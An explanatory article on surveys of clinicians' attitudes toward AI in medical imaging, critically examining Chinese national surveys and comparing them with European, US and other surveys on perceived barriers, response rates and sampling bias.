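# Clinicians' attitudes toward AI in medical imaging: perceived barriers and willingness to adopt

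## What imaging AI does and how surveys measure opinion about it

Imaging AI is software that uses machine learning to detect, measure, prioritise or describe findings in medical images, or to draft the report on them. Its main users are radiologists, who are the doctors who interpret scans, and radiographers, who operate the scanners. Since the late 2010s, researchers and professional societies have surveyed these groups and other clinicians about what they expect from the software, whether they would use it and what they think hinders its adoption. A perceived barrier is an obstacle that respondents name, whether or not anyone has shown that it slows adoption. Respondents often name missing standards, unclear law, doubtful products, staffing and the risk of misdiagnosis. The meaning of a percentage in such a survey depends on which software the respondents had in mind, how the researchers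 asked the question and who chose to reply.

### One scan, from scanner to signature

A patient whose doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot in an artery of the lung, may have a chest CT. A radiographer positions the patient and runs the scanner. Software can analyse the scanner's output and show the operator how to get a better image, and the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, has a device class for such programs. A reconstruction program then computes a picture from the raw X-ray measurements, and a machine-learning version can produce a cleaner picture from noisier measurements. A cleaner picture is not always more useful, and Fayaz-Bakhsh, Tania and colleagues (2026), in *What is Implementation Science; and Why It Matters*, point out that a physician may not care much how good an enhanced image looks and will want it tested on the clinical task (here,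 whether the clot is still visible). The radiographer decides whether the images are good enough to send on.

The scan then joins a queue. Triage software analyses each scan as it arrives and, if it finds signs of an embolism, alerts a radiologist or moves the case up the list. Under US rules, the software may not mark a spot on the original image or remove a case from the queue. The definition in the Food and Drug Administration's *Product Classification* database also says that the software passes on nothing from its analysis except the alert. The radiologist therefore still reads every scan, but in a different order. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), a narrative review, cites a hospital deployment in which reordering cut the mean wait for a report on scans that showed an embolism from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes. It also cites a simulation with chest X-rays in which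 the mean wait for critical findings fell but the longest wait could grow, because a case that the software misses drops behind the ones it flags.

When the radiologist opens the scan, detection software may already have marked suspicious areas. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) describes a recent example. Other programs also characterise what they find, for instance by rating how suspicious a lesion is for cancer. The US definitions of all these device classes leave the diagnosis to the clinician. The marks can save time, but Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology's Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage tools can also slow radiologists down, because someone has to work out which detections are false.

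Measurement software outlines a structure and computes its diameter or volume, or the change since an earlier scan. The radiologist can accept the measurement, redo it or leave it out. In June 2026 the FDA added a class for machine-learning measurement programs that the maker may keep modifying after clearance, as long as the changes follow a plan set in advance. A program may therefore change somewhat after a hospital has tested it, although the maker must keep a version history and explain how it will inform users.

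The last step is the report, the text that goes to the doctor who ordered the scan. Jeff Chang, co-founder of a company that sells reporting software, says reporting takes up 75% to 80% of a radiologist's day, which makes it an obvious target for automation. Drafting software analyzes the images and writes a preliminary text. It is at an early stage in the United States. The FDA has given "breakthrough" status to Aidoc's First Read, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026), and to a similar product from Harrison.ai in November 2026. The status speeds up FDA review but does not permit a company to sell the product. The company's own announcement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), describes the Harrison.ai product as investigational, with a radiologist reviewing, editing and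 approving every report.

A clinician also signs the report that interprets the images. Federal conditions for hospitals that take part in Medicare, reproduced in FindLaw's *Condition of participation*, require this of the radiologist or other practitioner who performs the service. There is a recent exception in Europe. According to Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, a September 2026 certification allows the company Vara to issue reports on normal breast-screening exams in 32 countries without direct review by a radiologist.

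### The five concerns

The names of the five concerns follow those in a survey of 5,142 Chinese clinicians. Ye, Ma and Abuhashish (2026) reanalysed the survey's results in *The collaborations among healthcare systems, research institutions, and industry on artificial intelligence*.

An industry standard is an agreed specification or procedure for building, testing, buying or monitoring imaging AI. Imaging Technology News' *Taming AI Sprawl in Radiology* (2026) illustrates what can happen without one. A radiologist opens a chest CT with a suspected lung nodule. One program has saved its findings in the hospital's image archive, another shows a risk score in its own worklist, and a third requires a separate login. Each defines "urgent" differently. Even if all three are accurate, the radiologist has to check them separately and reconcile their results.

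Legal guidelines would settle what clinicians may use the software for and who is liable, meaning who must compensate a patient for harm. If a program marks nothing on a scan, the radiologist agrees, and a tumour that was visible on it is found a year later, the patient might blame the radiologist, the hospital or the manufacturer. When Zanardo, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of AI on radiology*, asked members of the European Society of Radiology who will take legal responsibility for the output of AI systems, 45% chose radiologists alone, 37% chose shared responsibility and 12% chose the developers.

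Product credibility is clinicians' belief that a product will perform in their own hospital as its maker says it does. Harrison.ai reports that its drafts cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. A head of department may accept that figure and still doubt that it will hold with older scanners, a different mix of patients and radiologists who write in another style.

Workforce needs are the staff required to prepare data for the software, install it and keep checking it. Ye and colleagues report that 79% of hospitals in the Chinese data had no engineers working on AI research. The survey item, "significant workforce requirements", is vague enough that a respondent could tick it because the hospital has no engineers or because labelling images for a developer takes up much of radiologists' time.

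Misdiagnosis includes both missing a disease and reporting one that isn't there. For example, software might fail to mark a small cancer on a mammogram, and the radiologist, seeing no mark, might miss it too. Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence automation bias. In the Chinese survey, the concern about misdiagnosis came from a separate question about AI's effects on healthcare, so its percentage should not be ranked with those for the other four concerns.

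### How a question becomes a percentage

A survey starts with a population, such as all radiologists in Europe, and a sampling frame, the list of people whom the researchers can invite. Zanardo and colleagues used the membership list of the European Society of Radiology and e-mailed about 28,000 people. Other researchers have no single list. For *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1,041 radiologists*, Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues (2021) distributed their questionnaire through society e-mails, website bulletins, social media and their own contacts. This approach reaches more countries, but nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the researchers cannot calculate a response rate, the share of people invited who answered. The denominator is also worth checking when a reported rate is very high, such as the 99.9% that Ye and colleagues give for a questionnaire distributed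 through society networks and professional contacts.

One standard question form is the Likert item, which offers an ordered scale, usually of five points, such as "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Zanardo and colleagues used a five-point scale to ask 421 people who had used AI tools how satisfied they were with the tools' performance: 13% were very satisfied, 40% satisfied, 34% neutral, 11% dissatisfied and under 1% very dissatisfied. These results can be accurately reported as "most users are satisfied" or, by counting neutral answers as not satisfied, as "nearly half of users are not satisfied". Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes a further weakness of items that ask people to agree or disagree with a statement, which is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read.

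Questions about barriers are usually closed, so respondents choose from a printed list. The list affects their answers, because people recognise a plausible answer far more readily than they produce one, and they rarely add what the list leaves out. After the 2008 US presidential election, Pew asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. When the question offered five issues, 58% chose the economy, but only 35% named it when they had to answer in their own words. Of those who heard the list, 8% gave an answer outside it, compared with 43% of those who did not hear it.

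On a multi-select item, respondents may tick several answers, so a clinician who finds both missing standards and unclear law plausible as problems will tick both. Ye and colleagues list five perceived problems in AI research, and their percentages add up to 288, so the average respondent ticked nearly three of the five. The top answer, lack of industry standards, got 65%. About two in three respondents therefore recognised it as a problem when they saw it on the list, but the figure does not show how many consider it the main obstacle or would have thought of it unprompted.

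Tick-all-that-apply lists can also understate agreement. In *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply*, Lau and Kennedy (2019) randomly assigned 4,581 US adults to either a tick-all-that-apply list or a separate yes/no question for each item. The items were unpleasant experiences, such as losing a job and struggling to find another. Yes/no questions produced figures 8 percentage points higher on average, and Lau and Kennedy argue that these figures are more accurate, since people seldom falsely report experiences such as bankruptcy. Because respondents facing a long list tick only some of the items that apply, an empty box is weak evidence of disagreement. The 35% of Chinese clinicians who did not tick "standards" may include many who would have said yes to a direct question.

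The ranking of the items hardly changed between the two formats, which is somewhat reassuring if we only want to know which barrier comes first, but rankings of opinions may be less stable. In an earlier Pew experiment on personal traits, 78% said yes to a statement about honour and duty when it stood alone, but 44% ticked it on a list, and it fell from second place to fourth. On that list, the trait placed first gained about 14 points over the trait placed last. "Lack of legal guidelines" is more like a vague trait than a bankruptcy, so we can learn very little from a gap of two or three points between barriers unless the researchers shuffled the order. Comparisons between surveys are even less reliable. On some questions, Zanardo and colleagues allowed no more than three ticks, which lowers every percentage.

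### Sampling error and non-response bias

If chance alone decides who ends up in a survey, its results still differ somewhat from the truth, and the size of this sampling error is easy to work out. For a share p among n respondents, the usual 95% margin is

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.65 and n = 5,142, the square root comes to 0.0067 and the margin to 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The true figure would very probably lie between 63.7% and 66.3%. With the 572 respondents in Zanardo and colleagues' survey, a figure near 50% has a margin of about 4 points. A larger sample narrows the margin, but halving it takes four times as many respondents.

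The formula does not account for non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who do not. When the response rate is low, this bias can be much larger than the sampling error. For example, suppose a survey goes to 10,000 radiologists and 3% reply. If 60% of those who reply hold a certain view, compared with 30% of the rest, the survey result will be 60% even though only about 31% of the whole group holds that view.

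| | People | Share holding the view | Number holding the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 300 | 60% | 180 |
| Non-respondents | 9,700 | 30% | 2,910 |
| Everyone invited | 10,000 | 30.9% | 3,090 |

The researchers see only the top row, so they would report 60%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 points, when the true figure is about 31%.

The opinions in this example are made up, but the response rate is close to real ones. In their 2024 survey, Zanardo and colleagues heard from 2.0% of the members they invited. Two years earlier, the same society's survey for *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* received 690 replies to 27,700 invitations, or 2.5%. A low response rate does not bias the result if the members who didn't reply think like those who did, but we cannot tell from the replies whether that is so. In the 2024 survey, 274 of the 572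 respondents, or 48%, were using AI in their practice. The true share among all those invited could be anywhere from 1%, if no other member was using AI, to 99%, if all of them were. Both extremes are very unlikely, but it takes knowledge from outside the survey to say so. People who already use AI may be quicker to open an email about it, in which case 48% is too high by an unknown amount.

More replies at the same response rate would not reduce the bias, which equals the share of people who did not answer multiplied by the difference in opinion between respondents and nonrespondents. In the made-up survey, that is 0.97 × 30, or about 29 points. If the same questionnaire went to 100,000 radiologists and 3% replied, the 3,000 replies would shrink the margin of error from 5.5 points to 1.8, but the survey would still yield 60% when the true figure is 31%.

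## The Chinese national surveys of radiology clinicians

The names of the five concerns come from a survey of 5,142 Chinese clinicians, which had about nine times as many respondents as the 2024 European survey. The Chinese Society of Radiology (the radiology branch of the Chinese Medical Association) and the Chinese Medical Imaging AI Innovation Alliance (which links companies, universities and hospitals) ran this survey, and in May 2022 they ran another national survey with 6,347 respondents. Both surveys are large enough that sampling error hardly matters, but there are doubts about the date of the first survey, the people who answered it and the wording of the questions.

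Ye and colleagues had only the two organisations' published totals for their 2026 reanalysis, not the individual answers. So they could report how many clinicians feared misdiagnosis and how many had used an AI product, but not whether users were less afraid than non-users.

### The age of the data

The survey answers in the January 2026 paper by Ye and colleagues are at least seven years old, so its percentages don't reflect recent opinion. The paper's reference for the dataset gives an access date of June 30, 2019. Ye and colleagues explain how the questionnaire reached its respondents by citing an article from the same month, Xiao and Liu (2019), *Collaborations of Industry, Academia, Research and Application Improve the Healthy Development*. According to its abstract, the alliance had just compiled a *White Paper on Medical Image AI in China*. *中国医学影像人工智能20年回顾和展望* (2022), a review of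 twenty years of Chinese research on imaging AI, counts the white paper among the field's milestones and cites a notice of its release in the same journal issue as Xiao and Liu's article.

The survey therefore very probably took place in 2018 or the first half of 2019. This is an inference, since Ye and colleagues give no fieldwork date and their dataset reference leads only to the radiology society's home page. Only 20% of respondents had used an AI product, which also fits an early date, because by 2022 most doctors said their departments had one.

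Ye and colleagues do not list the age of the data among the paper's limitations, but it affects at least one of their conclusions. They report that 72% of Chinese hospitals have no AI research department, compared with about 45% in North American surveys, for which they cite a 2025 article, and conclude that the barriers look especially large in China. Six years of rapid change could account for much of that gap.

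The first survey's date also affects the meaning of its top two answers, "lack of industry standards" and "lack of legal guidelines". *The Growing Problem of Radiologist Shortage* (Meng, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) reports that China first approved AI software for medical imaging in early 2020 and had approved 70 such products by July 2023. Clinicians in the first survey answered before the regulator had approved any. Their answers were a fair description of 2019, but they are weak evidence about what Chinese radiologists think is missing now.

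### Who answered

The respondents came from 2,135 hospitals in 31 regions, an average of about 2.4 per hospital. Ye and colleagues describe them as radiologists, physicians and other specialists. However, the paper reports their experience in years of radiology and lists only imaging research interests, most often the abdomen (56%), the chest (45%) and bones and joints (36%). It is safer to read the results as the views of radiology department staff than of Chinese doctors in general.

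The respondents were also fairly senior. A third were in their thirties and another third in their forties, and about half were attending or deputy chief physicians with more than 15 years in radiology. Department directors made up 27% of the sample and deputy heads 13%, so managers were heavily overrepresented. Directors buy equipment, sign contracts and answer complaints, so they may well think of standards and law sooner than junior radiologists with long lists of scans to read.

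The reported response rate of 99.9% (5,142 replies to 5,148 questionnaires) is hard to reconcile with a survey link that spread through society networks and professional contacts. One plausible explanation is that 5,148 people opened or submitted the form and six forms were unusable. In that case, 99.9% is the share of forms that were usable, and the true response rate is unknown.

Other surveys give an idea of normal response rates. When the Chinese Association of Radiologists surveyed trainee radiologists in the winter of 2020–21 for *The price of pressure*, 3,666 of 12,208 eligible residents (30%) replied, compared with 2% in the European survey by Zanardo and colleagues. Surveys in China can achieve very high rates when the organisers have a list and some authority. For *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a national quality-control network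 selected 1,143 hospitals and invited up to five radiologists from each, and 6,726 of the 7,520 invited (89.4%) answered. Because Liu and colleagues knew whom they had invited, they could also compare non-respondents with respondents, and found that the two groups differed in age, income and family situation. Ye and colleagues could not make this comparison with the data they used.

Ye and colleagues take the 99.9% as a sign of strong interest in AI, but it does not show this if the denominator leaves out everyone who ignored the link. Still, the sample does not seem to be mostly enthusiasts, since 74% had heard of AI products but never used one. The concern that mostly users reply therefore seems less serious here than in the European survey.

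### Problems in AI research and fears about its effects

The five most quoted percentages come from a question about problems in AI research. Clinicians cited a lack of industry standards (65%), a lack of legal guidelines (63%), a lack of knowledge about AI (59%), low credibility of AI products (56%) and large workforce requirements (45%). These answers are therefore not reasons for refusing to use a product. A researcher training a program on chest CTs needs an agreed way to label nodules, permission to take the scans out of the archive and colleagues with time to do the labelling. A department buying a finished program needs a way to test it on its own scanner and a clear answer about who pays if it misses a tumour. Either set of needs could lead a clinician to choose "standards" and "legal guidelines", and the percentages don't distinguish between them. Ye and colleagues make the distinction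 less clear by describing the legal item as a lack of guidelines for using AI products in clinical tasks.

The organisers held much the same view as the respondents. Xiao and Liu list the field's challenges as a lack of industry standards, a standard for removing patients' identities from data, an assessment system and regulations. An organisation that already believes this will naturally include standards and law among the survey's answer options, and respondents who hear from it regularly may have learned to see the problem the same way. The answers may still be right, but this is a reason not to treat the survey and the organisers' statements as independent evidence.

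On the separate question about AI's effects on healthcare, 56% of respondents said that AI may lead to a wrong or missed diagnosis, 27% that it may perform poorly or fail to work, and 13% that it will have no negative effect. Respondents could supposedly tick every answer that applied, yet these figures add up to only 96%, whereas respondents ticked nearly three items each on the list of research problems. This suggests that each person could choose only one answer on the healthcare question. If so, the 56% are those who put misdiagnosis first, and many of the 27% may have feared it too, so the fear could be a good deal more common than the percentage suggests. If several ticks were possible, the remaining 44% could have named misdiagnosis but didn't, and the fear could be about as common as the percentage suggests.

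However widespread the fear was, most clinicians were still interested in using AI. Asked which uses interested them, 84% chose lesion screening and detection, the task in which a missed finding does the most harm. Disease diagnosis interested 65%, assessment of prognosis and treatment 64%, and medical education 41%. Only 3% called AI a passing trend of no practical value, and 8% expected it to replace radiologists eventually. Most (90%) said AI research needs considerable time for exploration, and 25% expected no practical results in the short term.

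In their discussion, Ye and colleagues contrast the "high interest" of 90% of clinicians with the 74% who had taken no part in AI research. The only 90% figure in the clinicians' results is the share who said that AI research needs considerable time, and clinicians who are sceptical of AI could say the same. The questions about collaboration provide better evidence of interest.

### Many wanted partners and few had them

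Asked what kind of collaboration they hoped for, 88% of clinicians chose research institutions, 50% chose companies and 25% wanted to form their own AI teams. Yet 84% had never worked with a company or a research institution on AI, and 92% had no collaboration with a maker of imaging equipment. The 88% and the 84% must overlap, so at least 72% of respondents wanted to work with a research institution but had never worked with one, or with a company, on AI.

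Taking part in research was also uncommon. So far, 21% had taken part without any result, 4% had published a paper, and fewer than 1% had developed a product. Experience with finished products was slightly more common: 20% had used one, 5% had helped to develop one, and 1% had done so with tangible results.

The survey had no question about why respondents lacked a partner, and the list of problems in AI research does not show why either. A clinician may tick "lack of industry standards" as a problem for the field but have no partner because no university is nearby. Lack of authority is unlikely to be the main reason, because even if every respondent with a partner was a director or deputy head, 60% of the directors and deputy heads would still have had none.

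Local capacity is a better candidate. When asked whether their hospital had a department for AI research, 72% of respondents said no, 27% did not know and 1% said yes. (Ye and colleagues report the 72% as a share of hospitals, but the "don't know" answers show that it is a share of clinicians, so large departments may be counted several times.) About 55% said their hospital had no department for turning research into practical applications. Only 10% had a structured reporting system in use. In such a system, radiologists fill in set fields instead of dictating free text, which makes it much easier to gather consistent data for training software.

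Ticking a box for collaboration is also much easier than carrying out a project, which takes staff and years of work. The respondents knew this, since half expected research to take more than two years to produce results and only 7% expected results within one year. They mostly wanted material help from a partner. Of the respondents, 88% wanted AI equipment and software, 73% wanted help with image-processing algorithms, and 60% wanted research support and funding.

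Only 0.3% of respondents named training in answer to that question, although 59% had named lack of knowledge as a problem and 52% asked elsewhere for regular workshops. Most likely, training was not among the printed answers and a handful of people wrote it in. If so, the 0.3% understates how many clinicians wanted training, since about half asked for it when it was listed as an option.

### Terms for sharing data

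Most of the clinicians were willing to supply the scans that developers need. Asked what they could bring to a collaboration, 89% chose image data, 76% clinical information, 70% help with labelling images, 70% knowledge of clinical needs and 52% feedback on products. These figures are best read as offers, because 84% of the group had no partner to contribute to. Ye and colleagues write as if clinicians were already contributing these things, which cannot be right for such a group.

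Asked which arrangement they preferred, 55% said they would share data free of charge in return for joint papers or patents, and 25% would do so in return for a discount on the AI product. The remaining 20% chose an option that covered either sharing data only within the hospital or selling it, so it is impossible to tell from the survey how many clinicians object to outside sharing.

On privacy, 74% thought it necessary to remove patients' identities from the data and to sign confidentiality agreements, 3% thought it unnecessary, and 23% were unclear about the relevant policies. The respondents were fairly senior and most were prepared to share data, so the 23% figure gives some support to the complaint about legal guidelines, at least in research.

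### The 120 researchers

The two organisations also surveyed 120 people at research institutions in 19 regions. Ye and colleagues describe a third group, from industry, but report no results for it. The researchers' answers about problems differed greatly from the clinicians'.

| Problem | Clinicians (5,142) | Researchers (120) |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of industry standards | 65% | 4% |
| Legal guidelines (clinicians) or legal responsibility (researchers) | 63% | 3% |
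| Lack of knowledge | 59% | 18% |
| Low credibility of products | 56% | 18% |
| Workload and staffing | 45% | 52% |
| Difficulty of moving into practical use | not reported | 53% |

People who build AI plausibly see somewhat different problems from people who use it. Of the researchers, 69% were under 30, 91% were postgraduates or doctoral candidates, and about 70% had never worked on a healthcare AI product. A doctoral student who trains segmentation models on a public dataset does not need a purchasing standard and will not be sued by a patient. The obvious problems for that student are long hours and the gap between publishing a model and using it in a hospital.

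The size of the gap is less certain. The researchers' list began with an item about practical use that does not appear among the clinicians' answers, and it described the legal problem differently, as unclear responsibility between the product and the practitioner. The researchers also ticked an average of about 1.5 problems each, compared with 2.9 for the clinicians, so they would have chosen almost any item less often. The 4% figure also represents only five of 120 people.

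The figures for researchers are unreliable because the paper's text and tables disagree. The share who had won a domestic or international award is 7% in the text and 70% in the table. The lower figure is much more believable, given that fewer than half had published a journal article. The share who wanted hospitals to help with image annotation is 56% in the text and 5% in the table, and the share who wanted research funding from hospitals is 39% in the text and 16.4% in the table. On data sharing, the text gives researchers the same 55%, 25% and 20% as clinicians, which looks like a copying error. In the table, 72% of researchers favour free exchange for shared papers, 19% favour product discounts and 9% favour payment.

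The 4% for standards and the 3% for legal responsibility appear in both places, which makes them more credible. But an error that turned 56% into 5% could also have turned a figure in the forties into 4%, and only the original dataset could rule this out. The clinicians' tables show no comparable contradictions. It seems reasonable to use the clinicians' percentages with the reservations above, but not to base any argument on the contrast with the researchers.

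### The May 2022 survey

When the two organisations surveyed the field again, 3,798 of 6,119 doctors (62.1%) said their department used imaging AI (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2022, *A survey report on the application status of artificial intelligence*). Of all 6,347 respondents, 90.8% had at least a preliminary understanding of it. The most commonly cited obstacles to the rapid development of imaging AI were a lack of experts (47.3%), poor data quality (45.7%) and imperfect product functions (40.4%).

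| | First survey (probably 2018–19) | May 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Question about use | Have you used an AI product? | Does your department use imaging AI? |
| Answer | 20% had used one; 74% had only heard of them | 62.1% said yes |
| Share of AI use that involved lung nodules | 88% | 89.5% |
| Question about obstacles | Problems in AI research | Factors that restrict the rapid development of imaging AI |
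| Leading answers | Standards 65%, legal guidelines 63%, knowledge 59% | Experts 47.3%, data quality 45.7%, imperfect products 40.4% |

Use almost certainly grew between the surveys. The first approvals came in that period, and *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021* includes a report by S. Liu of the Chinese Society of Radiology that more radiologists were using AI every year. But the difference between 20% and 62.1% doesn't measure the increase, because the first survey asked radiologists about their own use and the 2022 survey asked about their department's. If one radiologist in a department of ten used a nodule detector, only that person would have said yes in the first survey, while all ten could have truthfully said yes in 2022.

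Between May and October 2023, Liu and colleagues asked radiologists how often they had used AI to interpret images in the past year. Of the 6,726 radiologists, 3,017 (45%) said regularly or consistently, which is 17 points below the 2022 figure. A department can own a program that many of its members open only now and then, so the lower figure does not imply that Chinese radiologists were giving up on AI.

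The mix of hospitals in a sample can also change the result. In China, tertiary hospitals are the largest and best equipped, and secondary hospitals serve smaller areas. In Liu and colleagues' data, about 60% of radiologists in tertiary hospitals were regular users, compared with 23% elsewhere. At those rates, a sample drawn 80% from tertiary hospitals would show 52% regular use, and one drawn 40% from them would show 38%. Meng and colleagues also say that the 2022 survey found AI products mainly in tertiary hospitals.

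The obstacles are even harder to compare. Standards and legal guidelines were the most cited obstacles in the first survey but were not in the top three in 2022. China had approved dozens of products in the meantime, which may have made the lack of rules less obvious, or the second questionnaire may have offered different answers. If it included standards and legal guidelines, at most 40.4% of respondents chose each one, a drop of more than 20 points. If it left them out, the change in ranking is not evidence of a change in opinion. The first survey also asked about obstacles to research, while the second asked about the development of the whole field, and none of the published totals track the same people over time.

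Two similarities between the surveys remain fairly credible despite these objections. First, a shortage of people who understand AI ranked high in both, as "lack of knowledge" in the first and "lack of experts" in the second. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that only 45% of radiologists were familiar with AI, although 93% had a positive attitude to it. Second, the AI that clinicians used in both surveys was mostly software for detecting lung nodules on chest CT. Their complaints about products in 2019 and 2022 are therefore weak evidence about triage across many conditions or programs that draft reports.

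### Evidence since 2022

The May 2022 survey appears to be the latest in the series. More recent Chinese work comes from other groups and covers other topics. Xia, Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,339 radiologists and interns about text-generating models between October 2023 and May 2024 (*Attitudes of radiologists and interns toward the adoption of GPT-like technologies*, 2025). A hospital-management centre in Guangzhou, 广州艾力彼医院管理中心, published a report on AI in Chinese hospitals generally, *2025中国医院AI应用现状与发展需求调研*. The notice announcing the report describes current use as exploratory and shallow, and lists unreliable technology, unclear uses, blurred legal responsibility and data security among the remaining challenges. Legal responsibility was therefore still a concern in 2025, although the notice gives no percentage for it and the report covers far more than imaging.

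*Chinese expert concern and consensus on applications of artificial intelligence* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a recent statement on standards. In November 2025, 81 experts, most of them radiologists at university hospitals, rated 30 statements about AI in cancer imaging on a nine-point scale. The statements include calls for hospitals to harmonise image acquisition, for prospective studies or real-world evidence before a tool enters routine use, and for subsequent quality control to detect any decline in performance. Every statement passed in the first round, with 86% to 98% of the experts giving it at least seven points.

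The experts agreed so strongly on everything that it is impossible to tell which need they consider most urgent, and the organisers had chosen them partly for their academic work on AI. Still, Wu and colleagues write that clinicians remain uncertain about how to standardise data and how much validation a tool needs before a hospital deploys it. Chinese radiologists in 2019 could complain that there were no approved products and hardly any rules, whereas the experts in 2025 had plenty of products and wanted agreed ways to test them.

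## Surveys in other countries and specialties

Surveys outside China are smaller, and their most common answers differ from those in the Chinese surveys. Cost ranks high in several, and none of these surveys reports a figure for missing industry standards, the most common answer in the first Chinese survey. Part of the difference comes from the surveys offering different lists of answers.

The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) covers US doctors of every specialty. *Assessing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Imaging* (Nenow, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the views of breast radiologists. *Prepared or Unprepared?* (Rabiu, Zubair and colleagues, 2026) covers Nigerian health workers, from physicians to pharmacists. Two surveys each cover one specialty in one country: *How Indian Dermatologists are Utilizing Artificial Intelligence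 for Clinical Practice* (Sengupta, Panda and colleagues, 2026) and *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Perspectives Among Turkish Radiologists* (Eren Güzel and Bozer, 2025). *Radiologists' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in emergency radiology* (Centini, Fedorov and Perera Molligoda Arachchige, 2025) reports a survey e-mailed to radiologists around the world.

Three older surveys were done when few clinicians had used imaging AI. *Impact of artificial intelligence on radiology* (Codari, Melazzini and colleagues, 2019) is the first in the series of surveys of European Society of Radiology (ESR) members. *An international survey on AI in radiology in 1041 radiologists* (Huisman, Ranschaert and colleagues, 2021), the second of two papers from the same questionnaire, reports the hurdles radiologists expected. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*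 (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) compares specialists in Australia and New Zealand.

| Survey | Fieldwork | Country or region | Respondents | Response rate | Leading barriers or concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabiu and colleagues | Dec 2025–Mar 2026 | Nigeria | 761 health workers | Unknown | Lack of training 85%, poor infrastructure 71%, cost 61% |
| American Medical Association | Jan–Feb 2026 | United States | 1,692 physicians | Not reported | Conditions for adoption: validated safety and efficacy 88%, data privacy 86% |
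| Sengupta and colleagues | June 2025–Apr 2026 | India | 377 dermatologists | About 8% | Misdiagnosis 65%, patients diagnosing themselves 64%, use by non-dermatologists 49% |
| Eren Güzel and Bozer | Jan–Mar 2025 | Turkey | 244 radiologists | Unknown | No ranking reported |
| Centini and colleagues | Oct 2024–Aug 2025 | Worldwide | 57 emergency radiologists | About 1.1% | Accuracy 26%, fit with workflow 23%, cost 21% |
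| Nenow and colleagues | May 2024 | United States | 162 breast radiologists | 7.2% | Cost 72%, lack of trust 63%, software integration 62% |
| Zanardo and colleagues | Jan–Mar 2024 | Mostly Europe | 572 radiology staff and others | 2.0% | Cost 49%, legal issues 44%, lack of validation 35% |
| *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* | Jan–Mar 2022 | Europe | 690 radiologists | 2.5% | Reasons for not buying: doubtful value, doubtful performance, extra work |
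| Scheetz and colleagues | June–Aug 2019 | Australia and New Zealand | 632 specialists and trainees | 5.1% to 20.4%, by college | By rank: control by technology companies, liability, less reliance on specialists |
| Huisman and colleagues | Apr–July 2019 | Mostly Europe | 1,041 radiologists and residents | 2.2% to 13.7% in three societies | Ethics and law 62%, lack of knowledge 57%, software that may not generalise 40% |
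| Codari and colleagues | Nov–Dec 2018 | Europe | 675, nearly all radiologists | 2.8% | No question on barriers |

The last column mixes answers to different questions. The Nigerian and US breast-imaging researchers asked about barriers to adoption, the Indian researchers asked about apprehensions, and the American Medical Association asked which conditions would help physicians adopt AI. The Indian entry uses the counts in Sengupta and colleagues' table. In their text, they name misdiagnosis and over-reliance on AI (47%) as the most frequent concerns, but in the table more respondents worried about patients diagnosing themselves and about other doctors using AI.

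### Who took part

The ophthalmologists in Australia and New Zealand had the highest response rate in the table, 20.4%, and the emergency radiologists surveyed by Centini and colleagues had the lowest. Centini and colleagues collected about 5,000 e-mail addresses from recent journal articles, so they wrote to people who publish, and 91% of the 57 who replied worked in academic hospitals. Accuracy was the most common concern, named by 15 respondents, followed by workflow (13) and cost (12), but cost would have come first if two respondents had chosen it instead of accuracy.

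Recruitment can also inflate the share of AI users. In a 2025 survey of 80 people working in US radiation oncology, 85% used AI. According to the *ROECSG report*, the figure is probably high because the survey recruited at professional meetings and through mailing lists, which reach the most engaged practitioners. Rabiu and colleagues suspect a similar effect in Nigeria, where they recruited through professional networks and social media and relied partly on respondents to pass on the questionnaire.

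The table omits a survey by Alarifi, published in the *British Journal of Radiology*, because its respondents may not be radiologists. Alarifi recruited 322 "board-certified radiologists" in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay. It seems unlikely that hundreds of radiologists would look for work there. Even when Nenow and colleagues surveyed the 2,264 members of a US society for breast imaging, only 162 replied.

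Even if only a small share of workers lie, they can make up most of a sample of this kind. In a hypothetical example, 50,000 workers see the job, 25 of them are radiologists, and 1% of the others claim to be radiologists to earn the fee. The survey then collects answers from 25 real radiologists and about 500 false ones, so about 95% of its data comes from people outside the profession. The same problem arises whenever the target group is rare among those who see the invitation and nobody checks licences.

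Alarifi reports that younger respondents were more optimistic about AI and made more errors when judging misleading AI output. The statistical tests make chance an unlikely explanation for some of the age differences, but they can't show that the respondents read scans for a living, and younger members of the general public might well answer the same way. Some subgroups also look very small. The 87.5% of emergency radiologists who expected adoption within three to five years could be 7 of 8 people, and the 26.3% of paediatric radiologists who expected it later could be 5 of 19. It seems best to disregard these results until someone confirms the respondents' profession.

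### Law and cost

In the 2019 international survey, ethical and legal issues were the most commonly chosen hurdle, selected by 630 of the 1,024 people who answered the question. Five years later, Zanardo and colleagues found cost slightly ahead of legal issues as a barrier among European radiology staff. Legal worries may have faded as radiologists began to buy products and see what they cost.

This conclusion is doubtful because the surveys' answer lists differed. Huisman and colleagues split cost into two items, and 400 respondents ticked the cost of the software while 363 ticked the cost of developing it. Some ticked both, so the number who saw cost as a hurdle lies between 400 and 763. A single item for cost might therefore have been ticked more often than law in 2019 as well. The 2019 respondents also ticked about 3.5 hurdles each, compared with about 1.8 in 2024, so the drop for law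 from 62% to 44% is weak evidence of a change in opinion.

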